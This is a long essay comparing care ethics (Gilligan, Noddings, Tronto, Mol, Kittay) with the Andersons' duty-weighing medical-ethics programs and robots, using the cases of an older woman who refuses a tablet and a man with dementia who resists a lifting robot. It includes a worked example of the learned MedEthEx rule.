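# The care ethics critique of eldercare robots that weigh principles

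## Refused care and the question it puts to a robot

Care robots help look after people who are sick, disabled or old by lifting or washing them, bringing them medicine, or keeping them company. Since the mid-2000s a few researchers have tried to build care robots that can also handle moral problems. Among the first problems they chose was refusal, when a person rejects, in words or by behaviour, care that is being offered or given. Their robots respond by weighing the duty to respect the person's choice against the harm and benefit at stake. Critics who draw on care ethics, a moral theory that starts from relationships, dependence and needs in particular situations, hold that this weighing misses much of what makes care good.

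### The tablet and the lift

An older woman lives alone, and her mind is clear. At the hour her doctor has set, a small robot brings a pill to her chair and tells her it is time to take it. She says no, thank you. The robot can ask again now, ask again in an hour, drop the matter, or message her doctor.

Something close to this exists. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to find a patient, bring her medication, talk with her, and email an overseer (typically a physician) when necessary. In their *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good", they write that the robot chooses among only a few options and that they assumed the patient was a competent adult.

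The other case is invented. A man with advanced dementia is in bed in a care home, and a robot with padded arms comes to move him to his wheelchair so he can get to the toilet. When the arms slide under his back, he stiffens and pushes them away, and he says nothing anyone can make out. Lifting robots exist as prototypes, such as the Japanese RIBA II, and the man's behaviour is ordinary. People with dementia refuse care in words, by stiffening, or by pushing the carer away, according to *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions*, a plan for a research review.

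The two robots look very different, which is normal for care robots. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) apply the term to any device that becomes part of care practices and assists health workers in their role as carers. Their examples include a surgical robot, a machine that delivers sheets around a hospital, and Paro, a companion robot. DeFalco (2020), writing in the journal *Body & Society*, complains that definitions of "care robot" are generally almost tautological, since they amount to "robots for care". The loose definition matters little here, because both machines do a job that a nurse or a daughter might otherwise do, and both have to respond in some way when the person refuses.

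### What a refusal can express

A woman who refuses a tablet may have taken the drug for months, know exactly what it does, and prefer the risk of a missed dose to an afternoon of dizziness. Her refusal is then a settled choice, but she might also refuse because a sore throat makes swallowing hurt, or because a neighbour's bad reaction to the same drug frightened her. The tablet might send her hurrying to the toilet when she has visitors coming. She might believe she took it at breakfast. Or she might take it happily from her daughter and simply dislike having a machine stand over her. If the robot records only "declined", its record doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

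*How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) collects the known causes of care refusal in dementia. The person may be in pain, hungry, thirsty or uncomfortable. He may not recognise the carer or understand what the carer is trying to do. Depression, delusions and hallucinations also play a part, as does the carer's manner, for example when she acts too quickly or does not listen. Shame should be added to the list. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe mention that collecting urine samples can embarrass a patient, and a man being carried to the toilet has at least as much reason to be embarrassed.

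Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) point out in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* that the word "refusal" implies a deliberate act. A man who flinches from a cold metal arm may not have decided anything. Other researchers prefer to see such behaviour as meaningful communication that the care itself provokes. Someone who sees it this way will first try to find out what it is about, while someone who sees a decision will ask whether to respect it.

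Leaving him alone is not a safe default either, because repeatedly refusing care can lead to poor hygiene, infection or broken skin. Continuing despite his refusal has its own drawbacks, and the 2025 review lists medication and controlled restraint among the means carers sometimes use to get the care done.

### What a human carer can do

Experienced carers put most of their effort into knowing the person, rather than into deciding whether to obey or override a refusal. For the 2022 study, Backhouse and colleagues interviewed 12 care assistants from six English care homes and 20 family carers, all of whom physically helped someone with advanced dementia to wash, dress, eat or use the toilet. Throughout the interviews, the carers talked about knowing the person's moods and habits, what he can still do and what he can't stand.

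With that knowledge, carers wait, explain, simplify the task, leave and come back, or fetch help when someone's safety is at risk. One care assistant described a resident sitting in wet clothes who would have become violent if anyone had tried to change him. The staff were unhappy about leaving him but did so, and later it was fine. One daughter had learned to get her mother ready for bed before the evening nap, because her mother woke from deep sleep not knowing where she was and was then hard to undress. Staff also play down a task, saying they "just" need to check a pad and then there will be tea. This is close to manipulation, and a few of the other techniques are not very gentle. Some carers give a sharp warning when the person turns aggressive, and one wife said she lets her husband see that she is near tears.

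These are carers' accounts of their own work, so they probably make it look a little better than it is. The 2025 review by Backhouse and colleagues gives some wider support. From 71 sources and 15 interviews, they conclude that people with dementia accept help more readily when they trust the carer and feel safe, and that feeling in control and working together with the carer both help build that trust. The reviewers rated most of the evidence as middling in quality. It also applies much better to the lift than to the tablet, since the sources are about dementia and only one of the 71 deals with giving medication.

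Still, a visiting nurse could use the same repertoire in the woman's sitting room. She could sit down, ask what is wrong with the tablet, offer to ring the pharmacist about a smaller one, or come back after lunch. She might learn that the woman has a good reason for refusing and not press her further. Most of these steps come before any decision on whether to respect the refusal, and some make that decision unnecessary.

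### The vocabulary of medical ethics

When a verdict does become necessary, the standard method in medical ethics is principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. It judges cases by four principles. Respect for autonomy means not interfering with a patient's own effective choices, beneficence means promoting her welfare, non-maleficence means not harming her, and justice concerns the fair distribution of care and its burdens. Justice has little bearing on either case here. For the woman, autonomy favours accepting her answer. Beneficence and non-maleficence weigh against accepting it, hardly at all if the drug is a vitamin but heavily if it prevents a stroke. For the man, beneficence favours getting him to the toilet. Non-maleficence gives reasons for and against doing so, because a wet bed can damage his skin but a forced lift can frighten or injure him.

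The principles work as prima facie duties, an idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand. People should keep their promises, for instance, but someone who can prevent serious harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it. Ross thought that the promise-breaker still owes the other person something to make up for it. Likewise, a nurse who rings the doctor against the woman's wishes might be right to do so and still owe her an explanation. Ross gave no procedure for telling which duty is stronger when they conflict. People are supposed to use judgement, so a programmer has to give the robot some other way to decide.

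How much weight a refusal carries depends partly on decision-making capacity, a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the usual test in England, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, and communicate a choice. Backhouse and colleagues applied the same criteria when they recruited people with dementia for the larger project behind their 2022 paper. Where someone lacked capacity, they asked a relative or close friend whether the person would probably have agreed. In dementia, capacity often varies from one time to another and from task to task, according to *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*. The man may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation but still able to decide who puts their arms around him.

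Capacity also requires less than full autonomy. On the principlist account, a fully autonomous decision must be intentional, informed, and free enough from both outside pressure and inner constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. So the woman could pass every part of the capacity test and still not be fully autonomous if she is refusing because her throat hurts. The two sides of this dispute tend to disagree on questions such as whether her refusal then deserves less respect or whether somebody should see to her throat.

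Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. Forcing the tablet on the woman would be a gross case, and nagging her about it a mild one. The Andersons accept that even mild paternalism can violate a patient's autonomy, as when a robot reminds her too often or notifies the overseer too soon. Many philosophers object much less to paternalism towards someone who lacks capacity, which would seem to permit the lift, though the man would be no less frightened.

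Few people would want a robot to grant every wish, either. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe borrow an example in which a mentally competent older person asks a lifting robot to release her over the side of a high balcony. They say that neither the robot nor a human helper who respects her autonomy should do it. They also think a person's own view of good care should count for more in her home than in a nursing home, where many people have to live and work by shared rules.

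### Machines that make ethical decisions

Machine ethics tries to build machines that make ethical decisions themselves, whereas computer ethics has traditionally dealt with how people use computers. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, draws the distinction that matters most for care robots, between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design, as in a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns a pilot who is too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a situation, apply general principles to it, and work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor places ethical impact agents below these two, a category that can include nearly anything, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments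 on time, and full ethical agents above them, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Suppose the lifting robot has pressure sensors and stops whenever someone pushes against it. It is an implicit agent, because an engineer decided in advance that it should stop when any patient pushes. The Andersons' robot is an explicit agent, at least in a small way, because it uses a principle about when to challenge a patient's decision to choose between reminding her, leaving her alone and notifying the overseer. The Andersons argue that a robot needs a general principle to handle new situations, since nobody can foresee them all, and that it can cite the principle when somebody asks why it acted as it did.

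The Andersons think robots should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. Moor would not let a robot make every decision either. He separates its competence from the question of whether people should let it decide. He remarks that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to choose for herself.

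### The dispute

Machine ethicists treat the declined tablet as a conflict between duties that a robot can resolve well or badly. Their strongest argument is that a robot which brings medicine will do something when the patient says no, so it should act on a principle that people can examine and correct. Care ethicists doubt that a conflict between duties is the right way to describe the refusal. Their strongest statement comes from Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, who write that lifting, seen as a moment of trust-building and care, "requires human responsiveness and human attentiveness to be fulfilled". They regard this as one legitimate way to see lifting, and accept that some people would reasonably prefer the machine. The two camps do talk to each other. In 2014 van Wynsberghe helped to organise a symposium on machine ethics in medicine and care. In their introduction to its proceedings,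 *Machine ethics in the context of medical and care agents*, Coeckelbergh, Torrance and Van Wynsberghe (2014) wrote that jobs in these fields routinely require affective sensitivity, practical knowledge and ethical insight. No single paper seems to set out the whole care ethics critique of duty-weighing robots, and its parts come from authors who were often writing about something slightly different.

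## How care ethics came to describe good care, 1982–2008

The early care ethicists wrote about children answering moral puzzles, mothers and teachers, democratic politics, and people living with diabetes, not robots. They disagreed on points that matter a good deal for the tablet and the lift, but they all suspected that moral philosophers start too late, when somebody has to reach a verdict, and so have little to say about how people look after each other well.

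### Amy's answer

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral maturity by giving young people invented dilemmas and ranking their reasoning in stages, the highest of which rested on universal principles of justice. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, and the druggist will not lower the price. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, then varies the story to draw out the reasoning behind the answer.

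In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, compared two eleven-year-olds' answers to the Heinz dilemma. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy said he shouldn't, because if he went to jail he could no longer care for his wife, and she might die anyway. She suggested he might borrow the money or talk to the druggist, according to The Attic's *Carol Gilligan and the Book That Listened to Girls*. Amy scored about a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought she had answered a different question. Jake accepted that Heinz had to choose between theft and his wife's death, and ranked life above money. Amy assumed Heinz must do something for his wife and considered what he could do, including trying to persuade the druggist.

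When the woman refuses the tablet, Jake's kind of question is whether to respect her refusal, while Amy's is what to do next for her, since she still needs protection from a stroke.

Two children can show that a scoring system overlooks a kind of reasoning, but they can't show how common it is or that girls prefer it. Gilligan warned that the "different voice" is defined by its theme, not by gender, but many readers still took it to be women's voice. In an early article, *Beyond Gender Difference*, the political theorist Joan Tronto cites Zella Luria's critique of Gilligan's methods and Carol Stack's work on women and men of colour. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (1993) goes further and wants to stop talking about "women's morality". She argues that if caring comes naturally to women, it is instinct or habit, and philosophers can go on ignoring it. She also argues that the American image of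 the moral woman had long left out women of colour, immigrants, poor women and lesbians. The case against duty-weighing robots doesn't depend on any claim about women's nature, so this dispute does little to weaken it.

### Caring that reaches the other person

Nel Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, took the relationship between two people as her starting point. She calls them the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring is engrossed in the other person, meaning that she takes in how things are for him, and her energy shifts from her own projects towards his. That is still only half of it. Noddings gives a formal definition in which W and X stand in a caring relation if and only if

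1. W cares for X in the way just described, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

Noddings holds that if a nurse attends to a patient all afternoon and the patient honestly perceives no caring, the two are not in a caring relation. The nurse may still say "I care", but Noddings treats this as shorthand for something incomplete. She compares it to teaching, which is complete only when somebody learns. The nurse need not be at fault, since the patient may be too paranoid for anyone to reach.

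The recognition Noddings has in mind can be very slight. A baby gives it by wriggling with delight in the bath, and a student gives it by using what the teacher offered for his own purposes. The man with dementia would not need to speak; it would be enough if his shoulders loosened. But Noddings holds that the carer may not demand a response, because doing so is both futile and inconsistent with caring.

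Noddings does not discuss refused medicine, so this example extends her definition. The woman can refuse the tablet and still receive the nurse's caring, for instance by telling the nurse about dizziness she has hidden from her doctor. She can also swallow the tablet and feel that the nurse has merely processed her. Noddings writes that a person who gets the caretaking without the caring attitude "feels like an object". Whether she takes the tablet therefore doesn't settle whether the care succeeds, and judging the care by a chart of doses taken would give the wrong answer for both visits.

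Noddings is also openly hostile to calculation. Her example is Ms Brown, who has promised to go to the symphony with her husband when their child falls ill. The child is feverish but in no clear danger, and keeps asking her whether she must go. Noddings says no formula or probability calculus will settle this, and Ms Brown has to stop thinking about the problem in the abstract and look again at her husband and child. If she stays home and the child is asleep half an hour later, her decision wasn't therefore wrong, because its rightness depends on how faithfully she responded to the needs she perceived. This is a good description of how people make such decisions, but it leaves an outsider with hardly any way to tell whether Ms Brown decided well, which would be a serious gap if she were a paid carer facing a complaint.

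### Tronto's four phases and the refused tablet

Tronto gave care ethics a structure that people could use outside the family. With Berenice Fisher she had defined caring as everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair" their world, including their bodies, selves and environment, so that they can live in it as well as possible. In the chapter of *Moral Boundaries* reprinted as *Defining Care* (2008), she describes care as a practice, meaning thought and action directed together at an end. Neither an emotion nor a principle alone amounts to care. She divides the practice into four phases and draws a moral element from each. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, points out that the scheme both describes what carers do and sets a standard for how well they do it. Aimee van Wynsberghe later used the same elements to judge care robots. Tronto does not apply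 them to a tablet, but they fit that case easily.

*Caring about* means noticing that someone has a need, and its moral element is attentiveness. Tronto borrows the philosopher Simone Weil's idea of a mind that empties itself and waits, though she thinks Weil exaggerates how empty a mind can get. A carer has to set her own plans aside for a while, and ignoring other people's needs counts as a moral failing in itself. A doctor prescribed the woman's tablet some time ago, judging that she needed protection from a stroke. An attentive nurse would see that she also needs to be steady on her feet, and perhaps that she badly wants to get through tea with her visitors. A nurse with nine more calls to make will find this harder, which fits Tronto's argument that people can attend to others only if someone has met enough of their own needs.

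*Taking care of* means accepting that one can do something about the need and working out what to do. Its element is responsibility, which Tronto distinguishes from obligation. Obligations come from promises, agreements and formal duties. Responsibility is looser, and can fall on people because something they did helped create the need, or because nobody else will meet it. The nurse may have met her obligation once she has offered the tablet and written down the refusal, but she may still have a responsibility to the woman if she is the only visitor that day. The doctor who chose a drug that makes the woman dizzy shares that responsibility.

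*Care-giving* is the hands-on work, and its element is competence. Tronto argues that good intentions are not enough. In her example, a school orders a teacher who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and his superiors can say that they have taken care of the problem, but the children learn no mathematics. Competence with the tablet includes knowing whether it is safe to crush and whether the dose can wait until evening. A kind nurse who knows neither has not cared well. A health service that has the tablet offered punctually at eight and then considers the matter dealt with makes the same mistake as the school.

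*Care-receiving* is the response of the person who gets the care, and its moral element is responsiveness. Until this point the carer has relied on her own account of the need, and Tronto says the response is the only way to know whether the care has met it. She imagines a volunteer who brings a hot meal to someone with limited mobility. Feeding the recipient would be quicker, and the next client is waiting, but the recipient would rather feed herself. The woman's "no, thank you" belongs in this phase. Responsiveness also differs from putting oneself in the other person's place. A nurse who imagined being the woman might conclude that she herself would take the tablet, and learn nothing about the woman. Tronto wants the nurse to consider the woman's position as the woman expresses it, and to stay alert to abuse, because someone who needs care is to that extent in the carer's power.

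The phases overlap, and a refusal in the last one sends the nurse back to the first. Tronto expects conflict along the way, and gives the example of a nurse who notices something the physician has missed, although correcting him isn't part of her job. In the woman's case, the doctor set the dose and the hour, but someone else hears the refusal.

Tronto also objects to picturing care as something that passes between two people, usually a mother and a child, because few societies have arranged even child-rearing that way. Hämäläinen (2020), by contrast, argues in *Responses to vulnerability* that all care comes down to one person's attention to another's particular vulnerability, and that nobody can attend properly to several people at once. The disagreement affects who ought to hear a refusal. If care is a relation between two people, the woman is responding to the nurse. On Tronto's wider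 picture, she may be responding to a whole arrangement, including the prescription and the visiting schedule, and the nurse is only the person who is in the room.

### Autonomy and choice

Many feminist philosophers think that principlists, who equate respect for autonomy with not interfering, have too thin a view of autonomy. They hold that relationships form and sustain a person's ability to decide for herself, and can also damage it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of this view in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Noddings had come close to it in 1984, when she wrote that "my very individuality is defined in a set of relations". She cites the psychologist Donald MacKinnon, who found that the parents of creative architects had shown unusual respect for their children's judgement and let them make decisions early. This evidence is modest because it comes from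 the backgrounds of successful adults, but the general idea is hard to deny.

An older woman's ability to refuse a tablet depends on someone having explained what it does, a doctor who won't scold her, and a daughter who will visit on Sunday whatever she decides. A care-home resident whose objections have never changed anything may stop objecting, and the staff may take her silence for consent. So how a carer responds to a refusal affects how well the person can refuse later.

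A principlist can accept all of this as an account of where autonomy comes from. The disagreement is over the stronger claim that relationships are part of what autonomy is. If that claim is right, a nurse who tells the woman "it's your decision" and leaves her alone with it may have failed to respect her autonomy, even without interfering.

The philosopher and ethnographer Annemarie Mol made a different criticism of the ideal of patient choice. *The Logic of Care* (2008) draws on her fieldwork among people with diabetes and the professionals who treat them, and contrasts two ways of organising treatment. In the logic of choice, the professional supplies facts and options, the patient adds his values and decides, and the professional carries out the decision. In the logic of care, nobody has the facts and values ready at the start. A doctor may propose a target for blood sugar, but she and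 the patient find out only by trying which target he can live with, given his job, meals and fear of fainting. The patient contributes more by living with the treatment and reporting its effects than by choosing. Mol concludes that good care comes from continuing, shared attempts to fit knowledge and technology to sick bodies and complicated lives.

In the logic of choice, the woman's refusal settles the matter, and a later stroke would be the result of her own decision. In Mol's logic of care, her refusal leads to further attempts, and she and the nurse might try a different hour, a smaller pill or another drug. This approach suits a long illness with daily treatment, like diabetes, better than a single irreversible decision, such as whether to have an operation. It may also wear out a person who has had enough of adjustments.

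Mol does not support the view that machines inherently spoil care. Her page at the University of Amsterdam describes *Care in Practice*, a volume she edited with Ingunn Moser and Jeannette Pols, as an attempt to stop contrasting warm human care with cold technology. The contributors look at care as "tinkering" that involves devices as well as people.

### What a refusal tells the carer

Together these books imply a view of refusal that none of them states in quite this form. Tronto treats the recipient's response as part of care, and as the only test of whether the care has met the need. A refusal is one such response. It may show that the carer has mistaken the need, or that she has met a real need in a way that creates a new problem. Noddings's work suggests that the trouble may also lie between the two people and have nothing to do with the pill. Mol would add that the carer should now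 try something else.

A competent woman still has the right to refuse a tablet, and a care ethicist can defend that right as firmly as anyone. But a carer who only weighs the refusal ignores most of what can be learned from it.

The difference is larger for the man with dementia, whose refusal a principlist would weigh according to his capacity. On the care view, his stiffening is a response whatever his capacity, and it gives the carer a reason to change how she lifts him even if she never learns whether he meant anything by it. Compliance needs the same scrutiny, because a person who takes the tablet meekly but resents it is also responding, although the carer will find this easier to miss.

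This way of reading people can become insulting. Suppose the woman has thought about the risk, prefers it to the dizziness, and says so. A nurse who keeps looking for an underlying cause of her refusal is then treating a decision as a symptom. Tronto's instruction to take the other person's position as she expresses it offers some protection, but it will not stop a nurse who is determined to get her to take the tablet and can always find something else to ask about.

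Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, goes further than Tronto on reception. In "The Completion of Care" (2014) and *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), she argues that care is an achievement. A person can try to care and fail, and if the recipient does not take up what the carer offers, the effort is not yet care in the full sense. Kittay infers that recipients can have a duty to receive care graciously. Noddings had earlier suggested something similar. She thought that a person who feels no caring from someone he must keep dealing with should try to respond as though cared for, but that nobody can keep this up if he feels no caring from anyone.

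The strict version oddly implies that a nurse who gently washes an unconscious patient has not cared for him, and neither has one who does everything right for a man who believes she is poisoning him. It seems more natural to say that care comes in degrees, and Noddings's remark that unreceived caring is only "partly actualized" already supports this to some extent. Another worry is practical. If the nurse's care fails unless the woman accepts it, the nurse has a stake in her agreeing to take the tablet. Kittay's duty need not have that effect, because the woman can decline the tablet and still be gracious to the nurse.

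### Objections and replies

The oldest complaint about care ethics is that it is vague, and Tronto partly concedes this. She begins by saying that a good person strives to meet the demands of caring that present themselves, and admits that "striving" seems to excuse failure and "present themselves" seems to excuse not noticing. She replies that nobody can turn a practice into a list of precepts. She also grants that people need more care than anyone can give, so somebody has to rank their needs, which takes a theory of justice. She doesn't supply one, though she thinks Martha Nussbaum's account of human capabilities is a promising place to look. Principlists can't easily press this objection, since Ross gave no rule for ranking duties either.

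Paternalism is the more serious charge. Care usually passes from someone who can do a thing to someone who can't, and carers easily come to treat their own account of the need as final. Tronto raises this problem herself, and answers that only a society in which recipients have a real say can control it, and that a theory able to recognise the problem is better than one that presumes everybody is equal. Her reply is weaker than it looks, because recognising a danger doesn't protect anyone from it, and a nurse with a plain duty not to interfere at least knows when to stop. The worry is sharper with Noddings, because her carers are mostly mothers and teachers, and a clear-minded eighty-year-old is not a child. But Noddings does say that a carer who must use force or "strategies" on someone is already "diminished ethically", even where she has no alternative. That applies to a forced lift, and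 probably also to staff who say they "just" need to check a pad.

Others object that an ethic that praises absorption in other people's needs benefits those who want cheap care. Tronto observes that the people most inclined to sacrifice themselves tend to have the least power, and that carers without enough time or money become enraged, sometimes at the people they look after. A nurse who has missed lunch still has to see to her patient, and if she strikes, the public is horrified. Tronto argues for counting the carer's needs alongside the recipient's. She uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people whose advantages let them ignore how others get care and who has to provide it. In *Caring Democracy* (2013) she added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which citizens share the duties of care fairly.

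Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024), in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, show how hard it is for care workers to recognize their own exploitation. They quote a home aide who says that her job offers no money or benefits and that she stays for the satisfaction. They argue that such satisfaction can help keep bad conditions in place. These conditions affect how workers can respond to refusals, because everything care ethicists recommend when someone says no takes time. A care assistant with a few minutes for each resident can't leave and come back after lunch, and if a resident hits her when she lifts him, her safety matters as well as his fear.

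### Whether principles have a place

Care ethicists disagree about the place of principles. Noddings rejects ethics of principle as "ambiguous and unstable". She argues that every principle implies exceptions, and that people who think they hold a precious principle start to look down on those who don't. She also denies that a moral judgement must apply to everyone in similar conditions, since two encounters between people are rarely similar enough. She accepts rules as labour-saving devices, provided the carer knows when to drop them. The philosopher Virginia Held makes a related point about justification. In her example, a child should honour her father because this particular father deserves it, for reasons found only in the history of their relationship.

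Tronto is far more accommodating of principles. She does not want to overthrow the precepts against lying, breaking promises or harming people, and she says that "one should care" could be a universal principle. But she objects that a principle cut off from the practice of care can't show whether anyone is caring well. She considers care necessary to moral life but not sufficient, and thinks it needs a conception of justice beside it.

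A follower of Noddings will therefore object to the Andersons' robot because it scores duties at all. A follower of Tronto can agree that respect for autonomy is a sound principle, but would object that the robot applies it to the woman's refusal before anybody has found out what is wrong with the tablet.

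## Robots that weigh duties to answer a refusal, 2004–2019

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson spent more than a decade working on machines that follow ethical principles, and the first medical problem they took up was a patient's refusal. The robot that brings the woman her tablet came out of that work. It uses a rule they produced for an earlier program that advised health workers.

### Moral arithmetic

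The Andersons began around 2004 with hedonistic act utilitarianism, a theory that already resembled a calculation. It holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, giving equal weight to everyone affected. With the computer scientist Chris Armen, they wrote a program called Jeremy that applies the theory. For each action and each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be and how likely it is. Jeremy converts the first estimate to a number from 2 to −2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies them, and adds up the products for each action (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006).

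Jeremy's calculation leaves out the woman's refusal. In an example with invented numbers, the tablet will very probably give her a somewhat unpleasant afternoon, which scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Skipping it carries a small chance of a very unpleasant stroke, which scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so Jeremy would favour skipping the tablet. If the stroke were "somewhat likely", skipping the tablet would score −1.0 and Jeremy would favour taking it.

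Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory for a related reason, that it can permit violating one person's rights for the sake of a larger total. They preferred Ross's prima facie duties, but thought his reliance on judgement would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a procedure, and thought they could extract one from cases that ethicists already agreed about. They were following the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed going back and forth between particular cases and general principles, correcting each in light of the other.

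### MedEthEx, the adviser

MedEthEx covers a single situation, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The program uses Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, except justice, instead of Ross's seven duties, partly because medical ethicists agree with each other more than other ethicists do.

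Each of the two actions gets a whole-number score on each remaining duty. On non-maleficence, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm and +1 that it will prevent some harm. A score of 0 means that it makes no difference, −1 that it will probably lead to some preventable harm, and −2 that it will probably lead to severe preventable harm. Beneficence works the same way, with the patient's quality of life in place of harm. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, and accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous or +1 if she goes along with it but believes it is not.

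Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson (2015) explain in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* that the scale has no −2 for autonomy because the designers would never force a treatment on a patient. This is a large omission for the man with dementia, because it leaves no number for actions such as continuing the lift while he pushes the arms away.

These scores allow 18 possible cases, because the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the harm at stake is none, some or severe, and the benefit at stake has the same three grades. The team gave MedEthEx four of these cases, with the verdict for each. The three numbers in the table are the right action's score minus the wrong action's score on harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

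| The refusal | Right action | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A man refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more fairly comfortable months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
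| A man refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor believes that depression is the reason | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The program then learned a rule by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical conditions to fit a set of examples. It had to learn the relation "supersedes", which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. The four cases were its positive examples, and the same cases with the two actions swapped were its negative ones. The program started from the most general hypothesis, that every action supersedes every other, and then added and tightened conditions until they covered all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

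Writing Δ for the first action's score minus the second's, the published rule is that Action 1 supersedes Action 2 if at least one of these lines is true:

1. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

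A bound of −4 restricts nothing, because no difference can be lower than that. So the first line restricts only autonomy, the third restricts harm and autonomy, and the fourth restricts benefit and autonomy. Anderson and colleagues also put the rule into words, saying that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would mean "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence".

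People speak of such programs as weighing duties, but this one applies a list of learned thresholds instead of adding up weighted duties. The team rejected fixed weights as not expressive enough, and no set of positive weights fits both their cancer case and their antibiotic case. The cancer case requires the combined weight of harm and benefit to be greater than the weight of autonomy (2 and 2 against 2). The antibiotic case requires three times the weight of autonomy to be greater than four times that combined weight. The program accepts the man's refusal of the antibiotic because a fully autonomous refusal passes the first threshold, however much harm is on the other side.

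Under the rule, the worker should accept the refusal in the nine of the 18 cases where it is fully autonomous. In the other nine she should try again, except in the two where no harm is at stake and the benefit is modest or nil. Whether the harm is moderate or severe never changes the result. The advice therefore depends almost entirely on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx leaves that judgement to a person. The health worker answers questions about the case, and the program converts her answers into scores and names the preferable action, which she can follow or ignore. The team said it started with an adviser partly because a human user can supply information that a machine would struggle to get.

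### EthEl and the robot with the tablet

EthEl, the Andersons' next system, reminded patients to take their medication and decided what to do if they didn't, without a health worker operating it. The Andersons reused the principle that MedEthEx had learned from the cases in the table. They reasoned that the same three duties applied, and that notifying the overseer corresponded to trying again.

Before EthEl starts, the overseer enters five things:

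- the time for taking the medication
- the most harm that could follow from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the most good that could come from taking it
- how long it would take to lose that good

From these entries the system works out how fast the scores change. The worse the possible harm and the sooner it would come, the faster the harm score rises for reminding the patient and falls for leaving her alone. The benefit scores change in the same way. Once she has disregarded a reminder, the scores likewise rise for notifying the overseer and fall for not notifying him.

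EthEl reminds her once the scores make reminding preferable to not reminding under the principle. If she disregards reminders, it notifies the overseer once notifying becomes preferable to not notifying. EthEl accepts a refusal by taking neither action while neither is preferable, so it may report at noon a refusal that it accepted at nine o'clock.

The Andersons then put the principle into the Nao robot. According to AZoRobotics, a trade news site, the robot backs off if the drug is only a painkiller, but if the patient can't do without the drug, it might insist or report the patient to the overseer. The Andersons claimed in Scientific American that, as far as they knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

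The principle changed slightly when it was applied to the robot. In the magazine's wording, a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever leaving it alone would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This wording omits the condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. The Andersons may have shortened the principle for a general audience, but the overseer's five entries are all about the drug and also leave out why the patient is refusing it.

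### The refused tablet in numbers

This example applies the published rule to the woman's refusal, using illustrative inputs. For illustration, it also assumes that the scores change at a steady rate, and that notifying and not notifying have the autonomy scores that MedEthEx gives to trying again and accepting, respectively. The Andersons' descriptions leave both points open.

Her tablet is due at 08:00. It prevents strokes, so the overseer enters considerable harm, which scores 2, and says that it would take 12 hours to occur. To keep the sums short, he enters no separate benefit. The robot brings the tablet at 08:00 and she says no, thank you. After *t* hours, the scores are:

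| Action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | +*t*/6 | 0 | −1 |
| Don't notify | −*t*/6 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | *t*/3 | 0 | −2 |

At 10:00 the difference on harm is 2/3, and no line of the rule favours notifying the overseer. The third line comes closest, but it requires a difference of at least 1. The second line favours not notifying, since the differences for not notifying over notifying are −2/3, 0 and +2, so the robot does not contact the overseer. At 11:00 the difference on harm reaches 1, which satisfies the third line, and the robot emails her doctor.

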